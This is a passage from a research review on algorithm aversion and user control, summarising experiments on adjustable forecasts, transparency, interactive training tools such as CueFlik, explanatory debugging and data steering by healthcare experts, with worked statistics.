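| Laboratory | Any amount, on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 points |
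| Laboratory | Up to 10 points on every forecast | 76% | 4.7 points |
| Online | None | 47% | – |
| Online | Up to 2 points on every forecast | 68% | 1.3 points |
| Online | Up to 5 points on every forecast | 71% | 2.6 points |
| Online | Up to 10 points on every forecast | 71% | 5.0 points |

Letting people make even small changes to the model's forecasts led many of them to use it. The share who did so did not differ significantly among limits of 2, 5 and 10 points (p = 0.81). People also did not make the full adjustments they were allowed. Those with a limit of 10 points moved the forecasts by 5 on average, so Dietvorst and colleagues were surprised that those with a limit of 2 or 5 points did not go closer to it.

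The hope of earning more by improving the model's forecasts is a poor explanation for the choices of the group with a limit of 2 points. Even if every change had been in the right direction, an average error of 17.5 points could have fallen only to 15.5. The online bonus started at 50 cents and fell by 10 cents for every five points of error, so both errors would have earned 20 cents. The model's error on a particular set of students could be higher or lower than its average, so a small change might occasionally have raised the bonus, but this possibility is unlikely to have persuaded an extra fifth of the participants to choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but do not especially want more than that.

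People seem to want a say over any imperfect source of advice, not only algorithms. In a supplementary experiment, some participants could use a model's forecasts and others could use another person's. The option to change the forecasts by up to five points raised the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other person's from 21% to 41%.

### After people had seen the errors

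In both main experiments, people chose the model before they had worked with it. To test whether people would keep using it after trying it, Dietvorst and colleagues ran another online experiment, in which 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half of the participants had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could change them by up to 10 points, and a quarter could change them freely. The researchers then told everyone how large their errors had been and let them choose a method for the second round.

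People who could make changes were more satisfied with the way they had made their forecasts. For those with a limit of 10 points, the reported t of 6.59 with 614 degrees of freedom gives

η² = t² / (t² + df) = 43.4 / 657.4 ≈ 0.066

which is a medium effect by the usual convention. A limit on the changes did not make people noticeably less satisfied. Before they learned their results, however, people who could make changes were not significantly more confident that their method had worked well, so at that point the control had improved how they felt about the task more than their faith in the outcome.

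More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form for the next round. Of those who had been able to change its forecasts, 30% chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that control improves people's opinion of the algorithm itself, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another possible reason for the difference. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they received no feedback on their own judgement and may have had a higher opinion of it.

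The accuracy of the forecasts shows why a limit is useful. In the next round, the average errors were as follows:

| Method that participants chose | Average error |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 points |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.3 points |
| Model without changes | 18.2 points |
| Model with changes of up to 10 points | 17.9 points |

The last two figures do not differ significantly. Small changes therefore did little harm, while unlimited changes reduced the benefit of using the model. People chose their own methods, so the four groups may have differed in other ways, but the researchers randomly offered each participant either limited or unlimited changes. Those offered limited changes made smaller errors and earned more.

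In this task, greater acceptance was an improvement because the model forecast better than the people using it. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large changes may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a manager who has just heard that a large customer is closing down should be able to change a sales forecast by far more than a few per cent.

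### Adjustable and transparent forecasts compared

If people dislike algorithms because they cannot see how algorithms reach their answers, an explanation might work as well as control. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, compared explanations with control in a preregistered experiment, one whose plan they had published in advance. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, another website for paid online tasks, and analysed data from the 280 who passed two attention checks.

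Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The average was 190 bicycles, and the researchers told everyone that the model was off by about 80. The model added up a separate contribution from each feature:

predicted rentals = β₀ + f₁(temperature) + f₂(wind speed) + f₃(humidity) + …

Here β₀ is a constant starting value, and each f is a curve that can rise and fall. About half of the participants saw these curves, which showed, for example, how the contribution of temperature changed as the day got warmer. The others saw no information about how the model worked.

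Of the people who could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% of those who could not change them (p = 0.003). The explanation made much less difference. Of the people who saw the curves, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not (p = 0.72). There was also no sign that the explanation changed the effect of being able to adjust the predictions.

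Bohlen and colleagues do not claim that transparency has no effect. They calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect on forecasting errors as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, and nobody measured how closely they looked. The curves described the model in general and did not explain individual predictions. An explanation that people can explore or apply to the case in front of them might work better.

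The control also helped people perform better. Their average error was 128 bicycles when they could not change the predictions, 110 when they could change them by up to 50, and 100 when they saw the predictions and could use them freely. The last two figures do not differ significantly. All three are well above the model's error of about 80, so most participants would have done better to use its predictions unchanged. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions, which suggests that some people can improve on a model when they start from its predictions.

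The experiments also allow a rough comparison with the loss of trust in the 2020 face experiment. When two groups make a yes-or-no choice, researchers often test the difference with a chi-squared statistic (χ²), which measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the groups did not differ. Dividing it by the number of people gives eta squared:

η² = χ² / N

For the bicycle experiment, this is 8.98 / 180, or about 0.05. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, it is about 0.19 for the laboratory group that could make changes of up to 10 points and 0.04 for the three online groups combined. Correcting the face detector lowered trust, with an effect of 0.049. Choices and ratings are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but outside the laboratory the benefit of adjusting forecasts is of the same order as the harm that Honeycutt and colleagues found from correcting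 errors.

### Helping to design the algorithm

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts, a form of outcome control, does not change the model itself. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) came much closer to testing whether helping to build a model makes people accept it. They repeated the test of outcome control and added forms of process control, in which participants could choose which algorithm to train or which input factors to use.

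Choosing the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but changing the input factors did not. People with both process control and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, a workshop paper on the same research, concludes that people who have a say in building a model do not always rely on it more.

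This is direct evidence against the general claim that taking part in design makes people accept a system. It also shows that one kind of participation can work, though the difference between the two kinds is hard to explain. Choosing an algorithm may feel like a decision about the whole model, whereas dropping one factor from a list may seem too minor to matter. Yet changing a forecast by two percentile points is also minor, and it was enough for Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. Perhaps people care less about the size of their influence than about whether they can see its effect. Someone who moves a forecast from 60 to 62 knows exactly what she has changed, but someone who removes a factor may not know how the forecasts will change. People might respond differently to richer input, as when a company feeds its workers' own forecasts into an algorithm.

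Combining the two kinds of control may have added nothing because participants who were open to using an algorithm needed only one kind to accept it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' two main experiments, and in Bohlen and colleagues', roughly a quarter to a third of the participants who could adjust the model still rejected it. These participants might reject almost any algorithm.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reports that letting users choose and tune a forecasting model can increase their satisfaction and reduce the number of changes they later make to its forecasts. People do not always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst, so letting them choose could be fairly safe, at least when they can see each model's forecasts first.

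### Why the effect is hard to repeat

Cheng and Chouldechova ran their experiments on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Their results only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control, and they describe problems with reproducing research on these platforms. The other experiments suggest how recruitment could affect the result:

| Participants | Chose a fixed model | Chose an adjustable model |
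|---|---|---|
| University laboratory, student ranks | 32% | 73–76% |
| Mechanical Turk, student ranks | 47% | 68–71% |
| Supplementary experiment, student ranks | 46% | 69% |
| Prolific, bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% |

The share of people who chose an adjustable model hardly varied, while the share who accepted a model they could not change ranged from about a third to about half. The effect of adjustability therefore depends mainly on how reluctant people are to use a fixed model. On a platform where most workers would use one anyway, adjustability can increase use only a little, and a small experiment could easily miss the increase.

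Participants' attention may also have affected the results. Dietvorst and colleagues began their online experiments with a question to check whether people were reading the instructions, and turned away 107 people in one experiment and 206 in the other. Everyone who continued had to type out a sentence describing what they could do with the model's forecasts. A worker who skips the instructions may not realise that the model is adjustable, and will then treat it like one that is not. Careless participants would therefore shrink the difference between the groups even if the effect on attentive people were large. These are only possible causes of Cheng and Chouldechova's results, and there may be others.

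*Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion, suggests that the way people interact with an algorithm does matter. On average, people who received one of the treatments were 0.23 standard deviations more accepting than people who did not. If the outcomes followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person would have about a 56% chance of being more accepting than a randomly chosen untreated person. For treatments that changed the conditions under which people used the algorithm, the difference was 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that chance to about 65%. This category covers more than adjustable forecasts, so 0.55 is not an estimate of the effect of giving people control.

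### A control slider in an email assistant

Saleema Amershi, lead author of the 2014 review, also directly tested whether a form of control makes people accept an imperfect system. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails so that users could add them to a calendar with a click. They set its accuracy at only 50%, well below the 75% that people had expected in earlier tests.

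The assistant came in two versions, each of which handled 20 emails:

| | Cautious version | Eager version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests found | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly ignored | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 2 | 8 |
| Missed requests | 8 | 2 |
| Share of highlights that were right (precision) | 5 / 7 = 71% | 5 / 13 = 38% |
| Share of requests found (recall) | 5 / 13 = 38% | 5 / 7 = 71% |

Before using the assistant, some participants saw a slider that would supposedly make it highlight more or fewer emails. Such a slider normally sets a threshold. A detector scores how much each email resembles a request and highlights emails that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more requests but causes more false alarms. Other participants saw a dial showing that the assistant was 50% accurate, or a few examples of how it made decisions.

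In a preliminary study, people who saw the slider rated their feeling of control at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 for people who did not see it. In the main study, Kocielnik and colleagues measured acceptance before and after the 20 emails by asking, for example, whether people would use the assistant and whether they found it annoying. With the cautious version, acceptance fell by 0.81 points among people who had received no preparation and by 0.17 among those who had seen the slider. With the eager version, the slider made no significant difference.

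This result supports the 2014 article's view that control can improve attitudes, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 18 people saw the slider, and 23 received no preparation. Kocielnik and colleagues also made six comparisons, testing three kinds of preparation against none in each of two versions. A standard correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, and the slider's was about 0.015.

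The slider also did not do significantly better than the dial, with which acceptance fell by 0.29 points. Kocielnik and colleagues had designed all three kinds of preparation to give people more realistic expectations. The slider did this through labels warning that the assistant would either miss some requests or highlight emails that were not requests, and this warning may have mattered more than being able to adjust the assistant.

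The slider apparently did not affect the 20 emails, since the errors depended on which version the researchers had assigned. If so, the study tested the effect of believing one has control, much like the experiments with fake settings in social media feeds. A working slider could have had a larger effect, because someone who asked for more highlights and then used the cautious version might have been disappointed.

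The type of error mattered at least as clearly as the slider. People accepted the eager version more than the cautious one (5.65 against 5.12 out of 7) and thought it about 13 percentage points more accurate, although both were right half the time. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this is because people can ignore a false alarm but have to schedule a missed meeting by hand. However, the comparison is not quite even. Judging by the counts in the table, the emails for the cautious version contained 13 requests and those for the eager version only seven, so users of the cautious version also had more meetings to arrange.

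### Control over recommendations

Designers of recommender systems distinguish three kinds of user control. Input control lets people edit the profile of interests that the system uses, process control lets them choose the algorithm or change its settings, and output control lets them sort or rate the recommendations.

In *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control* (2026), Ain, Chatti and colleagues compared types of user control in a system that recommends learning materials on an online course platform. Each of the 184 participants used one version of the system. The type of control significantly affected how much control people felt they had, and input control had the strongest influence. The type of control had no significant effect on trust, satisfaction, how transparent the system seemed or how good people thought the recommendations were.

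Ain and colleagues nevertheless conclude that control has a positive influence on all four. The two findings are compatible if people who felt more in control also liked the system more, whichever version they used. But people who like a system for other reasons may also rate their control higher, so a link between ratings is much weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups.

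The success of input control here only appears to conflict with Cheng and Chouldechova's result, because the kinds of input are very different. A learner who removes a topic from her profile is correcting a statement about herself, which she knows best, and can expect to see different recommendations, whereas a person who chooses factors for a forecasting model is making a technical decision about other people's data. The outcomes also differ, since a person can feel in control of a system without choosing to use it.

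Earlier work on recommenders was generally more favourable. Ain and colleagues list more than a dozen studies in which control improved people's experience or opinions. For example, they report that control improved the user experience in Parra and colleagues' (2014) system for recommending publications, which let users adjust the algorithm's settings. They also cite Jin and colleagues (2017) as evidence that people have a lower opinion of recommendations when they have less control.

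More controls could also require more mental effort. Ain and colleagues suggest that designers of educational systems have offered few controls partly for fear of overwhelming learners. They cite a 2018 study by Jin and colleagues as evidence that control can have a positive effect on mental effort and acceptance of recommendations, so the fear may be exaggerated. People also differ in how much control they need. A music enthusiast might enjoy setting six sliders that someone else would ignore. In the course experiment, control over the profile was enough to give people a good impression, and further options mainly reinforced it.

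### Correcting a model's intermediate judgements

Some models let people correct a step in the reasoning as well as the final answer. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether an input has certain features that people can recognise, called concepts, and then uses only these to make its prediction. A user who spots a wrong concept can switch it on or off and see how this affects the prediction.

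Suppose that such a model has to tell two species of sparrow apart. It adds up the weights of the concepts it detects and predicts a Savannah sparrow if the total is above zero:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

Each c is 1 if the model detects the concept and 0 if it does not, each w is the weight of that concept, and b is a constant. In an invented example, a striped chest has a weight of 2, and everything else in a photograph adds up to −1. If the model fails to detect the stripes, the score is −1 and it predicts the other species. When the user changes the value of c for that concept to 1, the score rises to 1 and the prediction changes to a Savannah sparrow.

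Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people in two studies. Each person classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs as one of two species of sparrow. The models were right on eight of the ten. With emails, the results were:

| Support | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
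| Prediction only | 81% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% |

All three kinds of support helped significantly, but the differences among them were not significant. Being able to correct the model therefore added no measurable benefit for emails, although people mostly intervened where the model had detected a concept wrongly. When the model's final prediction was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction, which suggests that seeing the concepts helped people rely on the model more appropriately.

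From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that interactive concepts can improve on the prediction alone when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the controls. The last condition needs some caution because part of the analysis leaves out people who never changed a concept, and those who remain may have been more attentive or motivated than the average participant in the other groups.

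The results on trust are less encouraging. Bogani and colleagues suggest that inaccurate concepts may undermine people's trust in the model. When a prediction is correct, people have no reason to doubt it unless they also see that the model overlooked an obvious stripe. Similarly, the explanations in Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment exposed the weak email sorter's poor choice of words. Involvement of this kind can improve people's decisions while lowering their opinion of the model, and the lower opinion may be more accurate.

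### How far adjusting an answer resembles training

Almost none of the participants in these experiments trained a model in the literal sense. When they changed a forecast or a concept, the change did not affect how the model made its next prediction. Only Cheng and Chouldechova gave people a say in the training itself, and their participants made a few design choices rather than teaching the model over many quick rounds.

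Some of the reasons people like adjustable forecasts could also apply to training. If people object to algorithms because they believe algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, they should object less to a model that visibly improves after a correction than to a forecast they have to fix every time. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* also mentions doubts about algorithms' ability to learn as a possible cause of aversion. However, many of Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants expected an email sorter to improve without any feedback. Such doubts may have become less common, or may depend on whether people are thinking of a statistical formula or of something called AI.

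Other reasons apply less well to training. A person who adjusts a forecast gets the answer she wants, immediately and with certainty, but correcting a training example may change the model too little to notice, affect other cases, or fail to fix the one that bothered her. Training therefore gives people less control over any particular outcome, and Dietvorst and colleagues think people want that control. Cheng and Chouldechova's finding on input factors is consistent with this, since influence over those factors is also indirect and did not make people more willing to use the model.

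The experiments also differed in how much work they required. In the forecasting experiments, participants could leave a forecast alone if they agreed with it or did not care, and many made smaller changes than the rules allowed. In the face experiments, participants had to correct every error. People may like being able to intervene but not having to, which would help to explain why control raised acceptance in the forecasting experiments and lowered trust in the face experiments. An email program that lets users retrain its filter whenever they want is closer to the forecasting experiments than a program that asks for 20 labels before it starts.

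It is also much easier to limit how much people change forecasts than how much they change a model by training it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but with a limit of 10 points the damage was small and affected only their own bonuses. If they had been training the model, each mistaken correction could have altered its forecasts for other students, including forecasts used by people who had never corrected the model.

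## Experiments in which people's input changes the model

When a model learns from people's input, both their good corrections and their mistakes change its later answers. Experiments with such models can therefore measure whether people improved the model, which experiments with a fixed model cannot do. They are less informative about acceptance, because nearly all of them compare different ways of training the model, without a control group of people who don't train it.

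### Teaching an image search by example

*CueFlik* (Fogarty, Tan and colleagues, 2008) presents a web image search program that users train with examples. Someone searching for pictures of a stereo may want only product photos, which are hard to ask for in keywords. They mark a few pictures as good examples and a few as bad ones, and the program re-ranks up to 1,000 search results to match. They can then add more examples, or save the resulting rule and apply it to another search, such as one for phones.

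The program has to work out what the good examples have in common. It compares any two pictures on several properties, including hue, brightness, texture and overall shape, and adds up the differences:

distance = w₁ × difference in hue + w₂ × difference in shape + …

After each new example, it adjusts the weights (the w's) to bring pictures with the same label close together while keeping the examples as a whole spread out. It then scores every picture in the results:

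score = 1 − d₊ / (d₊ + d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance to the nearest good example and d₋ the distance to the nearest bad one. In an invented case with only two properties, a picture differs from the nearest good example by 0.2 in hue and 0.8 in shape, and from the nearest bad one by 0.7 in hue and 0.3 in shape. With equal weights of 0.5, both distances are 0.5 and so is the score. The user never sees the weights, but can change how the program measures similarity by adding examples. If these lead the program to weight hue at 0.9 and shape at 0.1, the distances become 0.26 and 0.66, and the score rises to about 0.72.

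Fogarty and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to train rules with six versions of the program. For each rule, a volunteer received a printed sheet of ten target pictures with a label such as "product photo", and had two and a half minutes to train the rule to rank similar pictures near the top. The researchers removed the targets from the on-screen results so that volunteers couldn't mark them as good examples. They measured each rule's quality by how far the hidden targets rose in the ranking.

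Three versions showed the entire ranking during training, and three showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. With the shorter display, people trained better rules (p = 0.044), used fewer examples (p = 0.013) and finished sooner (p = 0.024). Fogarty and colleagues suggest that the full ranking drew people's attention to borderline pictures in the middle, where they kept finding small faults to correct. In a 2011 summary, *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues add that a program given many borderline pictures may start to learn irrelevant details of them.

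Some versions also displayed pictures that the program could not classify with confidence, as in active learning. These pictures made no significant difference to the quality of the rules, although the robot Simon had learned better when it asked about uncertain cases. The results may differ because Simon's teachers were answering direct questions, while CueFlik's users could ignore the pictures.

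Ten of the 12 participants remarked on how well CueFlik helped them rank pictures, and at least five said without prompting that they wanted something like it in their own search engine. But they were comparing it with ordinary keyword search, so they may have been praising the better results, the chance to train the program, or the novelty of the tool.

### What the program learned from people's examples

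Participants also invented rules, such as "sports action shots" and "underwater images with fish in them". CueFlik cannot recognise sport or fish, yet many of these rules worked surprisingly well. Fogarty and colleagues explain that among the results for "football", action shots tend to look different from other pictures. For example, they may be close-ups that show little of the field's colour.

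A rule like this depends on a spurious feature. It works because the keyword search has already narrowed the pictures to football, and there is no reason to expect it to find an action shot among holiday photographs. The person who trained it sees only that it works. Some participants discovered the difference between appearance and meaning when they tried to refine a good visual rule by adding examples of the same subject that looked different. The ranking then changed in ways they found unpredictable.

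Fogarty and colleagues tested whether a rule could be useful in more than one search. People trained rules for three related searches, either starting afresh each time or carrying the previous rule over. Those who carried a rule over gave fewer examples (17.4 against 24.2 on average) and spent less time (119 seconds against 134), and the quality of the results did not differ significantly. An old rule is therefore a useful starting point, but the experiment did not test how well it would have done alone, since people could add examples whenever it fell short.

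### Better examples, and training for too long

The best and worst matches closely resemble pictures the user has already labelled, so labelling them improves the program little. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009), in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, tried showing a more varied selection. Their program divides the pictures into probable matches and probable non-matches. It then repeatedly picks from each set the picture that is least like those already picked and most like those remaining. This selection gives the user an overview of what the program currently accepts and rejects, and also provides more useful examples to label.

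Twenty people tried the display of best and worst matches and four kinds of overview, training two rules with each. Every version showed 84 pictures at a time, so the number of pictures on screen could not explain the results. The table gives the average position of the hidden targets among about 1,000 pictures (lower is better). The "best point" is when a rule first came within 5% of its best result in that task.

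| | Best and worst matches | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average position at the best point | 149 | 128 |
| Time taken to reach it | 120 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Average position at the end | 223 | 178 |
| Total training time | 176 seconds | 197 seconds |

The overviews led to significantly better rules, both at the best point and at the end. The difference in time to the best point was not significant. With either kind of display, people kept training after the best point and made their rules worse. Users of the overviews spent 89 of their 197 seconds training past the best point and lost 49 places. Users of the other display lost 74 places in 56 seconds, though the difference in places lost could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

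Part of this decline arises because the researchers picked the best point in hindsight, and the highest point of a fluctuating series is usually better than its last. But participants noticed a decline too. One said that the program sometimes started out well, "but as I kept going it did worse". They could not know that they had passed the best point, because the pictures that would have shown it were hidden, and in ordinary use there is no sheet of targets.

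The most conscientious users may therefore overfit a model the most. A developer can guard against this by testing each version on examples that nobody used for training.

The overviews clearly improved the model but did not noticeably improve people's attitudes toward the program. After using each version, participants rated their agreement with five statements, including whether they had felt confused or frustrated and whether the method was easy to use. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues found no significant difference in these ratings between the overviews and the older display, even though participants saw a score for their rule after every task. However, the statements were more about training than about the finished rule, and with only 20 participants the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

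### Undoing mistakes

Participants in the 2009 experiment could not go back to an earlier version of a rule when they saw it getting worse. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues added an undo function and a visual history for the next experiment, described in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2010). Users could remove examples, reverse a step or click on an earlier version to restore it.

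According to the 2011 summary, people revised their work in 68% of the tasks that allowed it. They ended with better rules in the same amount of time, although the 2010 abstract reports this benefit only for difficult concepts. One participant compared training without revision to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". The rules still got somewhat worse before people stopped, so people who could go back did not always know when to do so.

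The history also contained a graph of each version's estimated reliability, meant to help with that. The program calculated the estimate by leave-one-out cross-validation. With 20 labelled pictures, it trains on 19, tests the rule on the remaining one, and repeats this until it has tested each picture once. If 18 of the 20 tests succeed, the estimate is 90%.

The history made people spend more time and effort without improving their rules overall. Some tried to push the graph upwards instead of using it as a guide. One admitted focusing on this rather than on the pictures: "I wanted the graph to go up". The estimate is a poor target because it covers only the pictures that the user has chosen to label, so adding a few obvious examples can raise it without improving the rule on the cases that matter. Specialists know this weakness, but a non-expert has good reason to trust a rising line. A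 tool that reports quality badly could therefore raise people's confidence in a model they are overfitting.

### Asking a classifier for its reasons

A CueFlik user teaches by example and has to guess what the program has learned. In *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) let people ask why a text classifier had put a message in one folder and not another. A bar graph showed the words behind the decision, and people could correct the classifier by changing the bars.

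A naive Bayes classifier treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the evidence together. If it has two equally common folders, Résumés and News, the odds that a message belongs in Résumés are

odds = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

Each r shows how many times more common a word is in résumés than in news. Suppose the classifier has learned that "job" is three times more common in news, so its r is 1/3. If the other words in a message favour Résumés by two to one, the odds for Résumés are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and the classifier wrongly files the message under News. A user who sees this can drag the bar for "job" to an r of 3. The odds become 2 × 3 = 6, and the message moves to Résumés.

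The same change affects every other message that contains "job". An article about job losses, whose other words favour News by two to one, used to have odds of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for Résumés and was correctly filed under News. Its odds are now 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, so it moves to Résumés too. The user may not notice, or may see the article change folders for no apparent reason.

Most participants significantly improved the accuracy of their classifiers, but they had trouble with this kind of side effect, as Amershi and colleagues report in the 2014 review. Participants also found it hard to decide which of the thousands of words to adjust. Because feature feedback has such a wide reach, one ill-judged change can do a lot of damage.

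Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, developed the idea into a general approach in which the system explains each prediction and the user explains any correction back to it. Their prototype increased participants' understanding of the learning system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently, though that second figure is the maximum gain, not the average. Neither figure measures acceptance, and better understanding can lower acceptance as well as raise it. It lowered acceptance when Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants saw which words the weak email sorter relied on.

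The evidence on satisfaction comes from Kulesza and colleagues' 2012 study of a music recommender. Participants received a 15-minute tutorial on how the recommender worked and how each control, such as rating a song or asking for more of a certain quality, would affect it. Amershi and colleagues report that participants responded well to learning these details, and that those who learned more about the recommender while using it were more satisfied with its choices.

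That result has at least three possible explanations. Understanding the recommender may be satisfying in itself. It may also have helped people give better feedback, so that the recommender played them better music. Or people who were enjoying the music may have paid more attention to how the program worked. The researchers did not control how much each person learned, so the link between learning and satisfaction is consistent with all three.

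### Novices compared with experienced teachers

Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019), in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, asked whether novices could do as well as people who regularly teach models. Their study used a text classification tool in which the user searches for articles, labels them and defines features as lists of keywords, such as football terms.

The researchers first watched six experienced teachers build a classifier for articles about films and television. The teachers began by searching for clear examples, then labelled articles that the classifier was unsure about. Once it separated the two kinds of article well, they looked for articles it would get wrong. Nobody tried to fix every error. All six thought it was important to test the classifier on unseen articles, but only one did so in the 35 minutes available. Even people who know that a model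 needs testing may put it off when time is short, which makes it less surprising that non-experts overlook it.

Wall and colleagues turned these habits into short tips, such as changing the method of search often or creating a feature that explains an error. They then recruited 24 novices, who watched about 15 minutes of training videos and had to pass a quiz. Each had 45 minutes to build a classifier for travel articles from a collection of 90,000. Half received the tips on screen while they worked, sent by a researcher who followed fixed rules. Three more experienced teachers did the same task without tips.

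The researchers measured quality with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Median F1 | Median mental demand (1–7) | Median frustration (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced teachers (3) | 0.29 | 5 | 4 |
| Novices with tips | 0.24 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Novices without tips | 0.22 | 5 | 2.5 |

Wall and colleagues conclude that novices built models of similar quality to those of experts. The medians are close, but the comparison is weak evidence because it includes only three experts, and the researchers call it an "anecdotal baseline". All the classifiers were also poor. A classifier at the experts' level, with an F1 of about 0.29, might have a precision of 20% and a recall of 50%, which means it would pick four wrong articles for every right one and miss half of the travel articles. The researchers had not expected high quality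 after 45 minutes. A longer task might have widened the gap, because experts may know better how to keep improving a model after the easy gains.

The benefit of the tips is also uncertain. Novices with tips did not build significantly better classifiers than novices without them (p = 0.34). According to the abstract, the novices with tips found the task less demanding and less effortful, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.09 for mental demand and 0.58 for effort).

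The ratings suggest that the people who build the best classifiers can enjoy the work least. The experienced teachers built the best classifiers and were the most frustrated, perhaps because they knew how much better a classifier could be with more time. Several novices enjoyed the work, and one said it "feels like a game". All three groups gave their own success a median rating of 4 out of 7. Novices who find teaching fun may be more willing to continue, but their enjoyment is weak evidence that the resulting model is fit to use.

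### Health workers who edit the training data

Most people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the subject. But *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees who had cared for patients with diabetes. It gave them a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from eight kinds of information, such as blood pressure, body mass index and age.

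The training data had known faults. It included far more patients without diabetes than with it, and many measurements were zero. A nurse can recognize a body mass index of zero as a missing measurement, but an algorithm may treat it as a real value.

Half of the participants had manual control. They could leave out any kind of information and set upper and lower limits on the rest, and the model would ignore records outside those limits. The other half had automated control, where the system found faults in the data and proposed corrections, which participants could review and approve with a click. Both groups saw explanations of the data and the model, and had ten minutes to retrain the model as often as they liked.

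| | Manual control (37 people) | Automated control (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who beat the original model's accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Share of attempted changes that raised accuracy | 71% | 51% |
| Change in trust | No significant change (p = 0.79) | No significant change (p = 0.40) |

Manual control led to significantly more accurate models but took many more clicks. This is good evidence that people with relevant knowledge can improve a model when they have the means to apply it. But participants could try change after change to see what raised the accuracy figure, which risks overfitting. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that direct control over the data could also introduce bias unless AI specialists check the results. A doctor who excludes very old patients because their records are messy may get a more accurate model that is useless for those patients.

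According to the abstract, manual control improved the model "while maintaining trust". Both groups rated their trust slightly higher after the task than before it, but the increases were well within what chance could produce, and the two groups did not differ (p = 0.90). The study does not prove that trust stayed the same, because with 37 people in a group, a test of this kind has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation and would usually miss a smaller one.

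The timing of the first questionnaire makes an effect harder to find. Participants filled it in after watching tutorials and while they already had access to the controls. If knowing that one can change a model is enough to raise trust, as the experiments with adjustable forecasts might suggest, the "before" rating would already include the increase. Both groups also had some influence on the data, so the study has no comparison with people who had none.

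In their comments, many participants said they trusted the model more after adjusting it themselves or seeing its data quality score go up. Others were uneasy about having so much power, and one wrote that "incorrect changes can be too risky". Some became sceptical when their own changes made the model worse. If these reactions partly cancelled out, an unchanged average could hide real changes in individual people.

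An earlier study from the same group, *EXMOS* (2024), examined which explanations health workers need for this kind of work, using a quantitative study of 70 people and interviews with 30. Explanations of the model alone were not enough to guide changes to the data. Combining them with explanations of the data worked best. Control over training data therefore seems of limited use to experts who cannot see what is wrong with the data.

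### Building a personal content filter

Non-experts can also create a classifier by describing what they want to a language model in ordinary words. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2025) compared this method with two older ones. They asked 37 people who could not program to create filters for unwanted online content by labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model.

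Prompting produced the best filters overall, but participants did not always prefer it, and the method they wanted to start with depended on the situation. People who can describe what bothers them can easily write a prompt or a rule, but those who can only recognize it may find it easier to label examples. All three methods became difficult when people tried to refine a filter that was nearly right, and some worked around this by putting examples or rule-like instructions into their prompts.

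Like CueFlik's users, people with easier tools can get a usable model quickly but still struggle to tell whether the next change will help. The experiment also shows again that people don't necessarily prefer the method that gives the best model.

### Separating involvement from improvement

Real training also changes the model, so the people who train it may rate it higher only because it has improved. For example, if a company lets some of its staff train an email filter while their colleagues use the original, the trainers may give higher ratings because their filter works better, even if being involved had no effect on their opinion.

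These invented figures, average satisfaction ratings out of 7, show what it would take to separate involvement from improvement:

| | Uses the original filter | Uses a trained filter |
|---|---|---|
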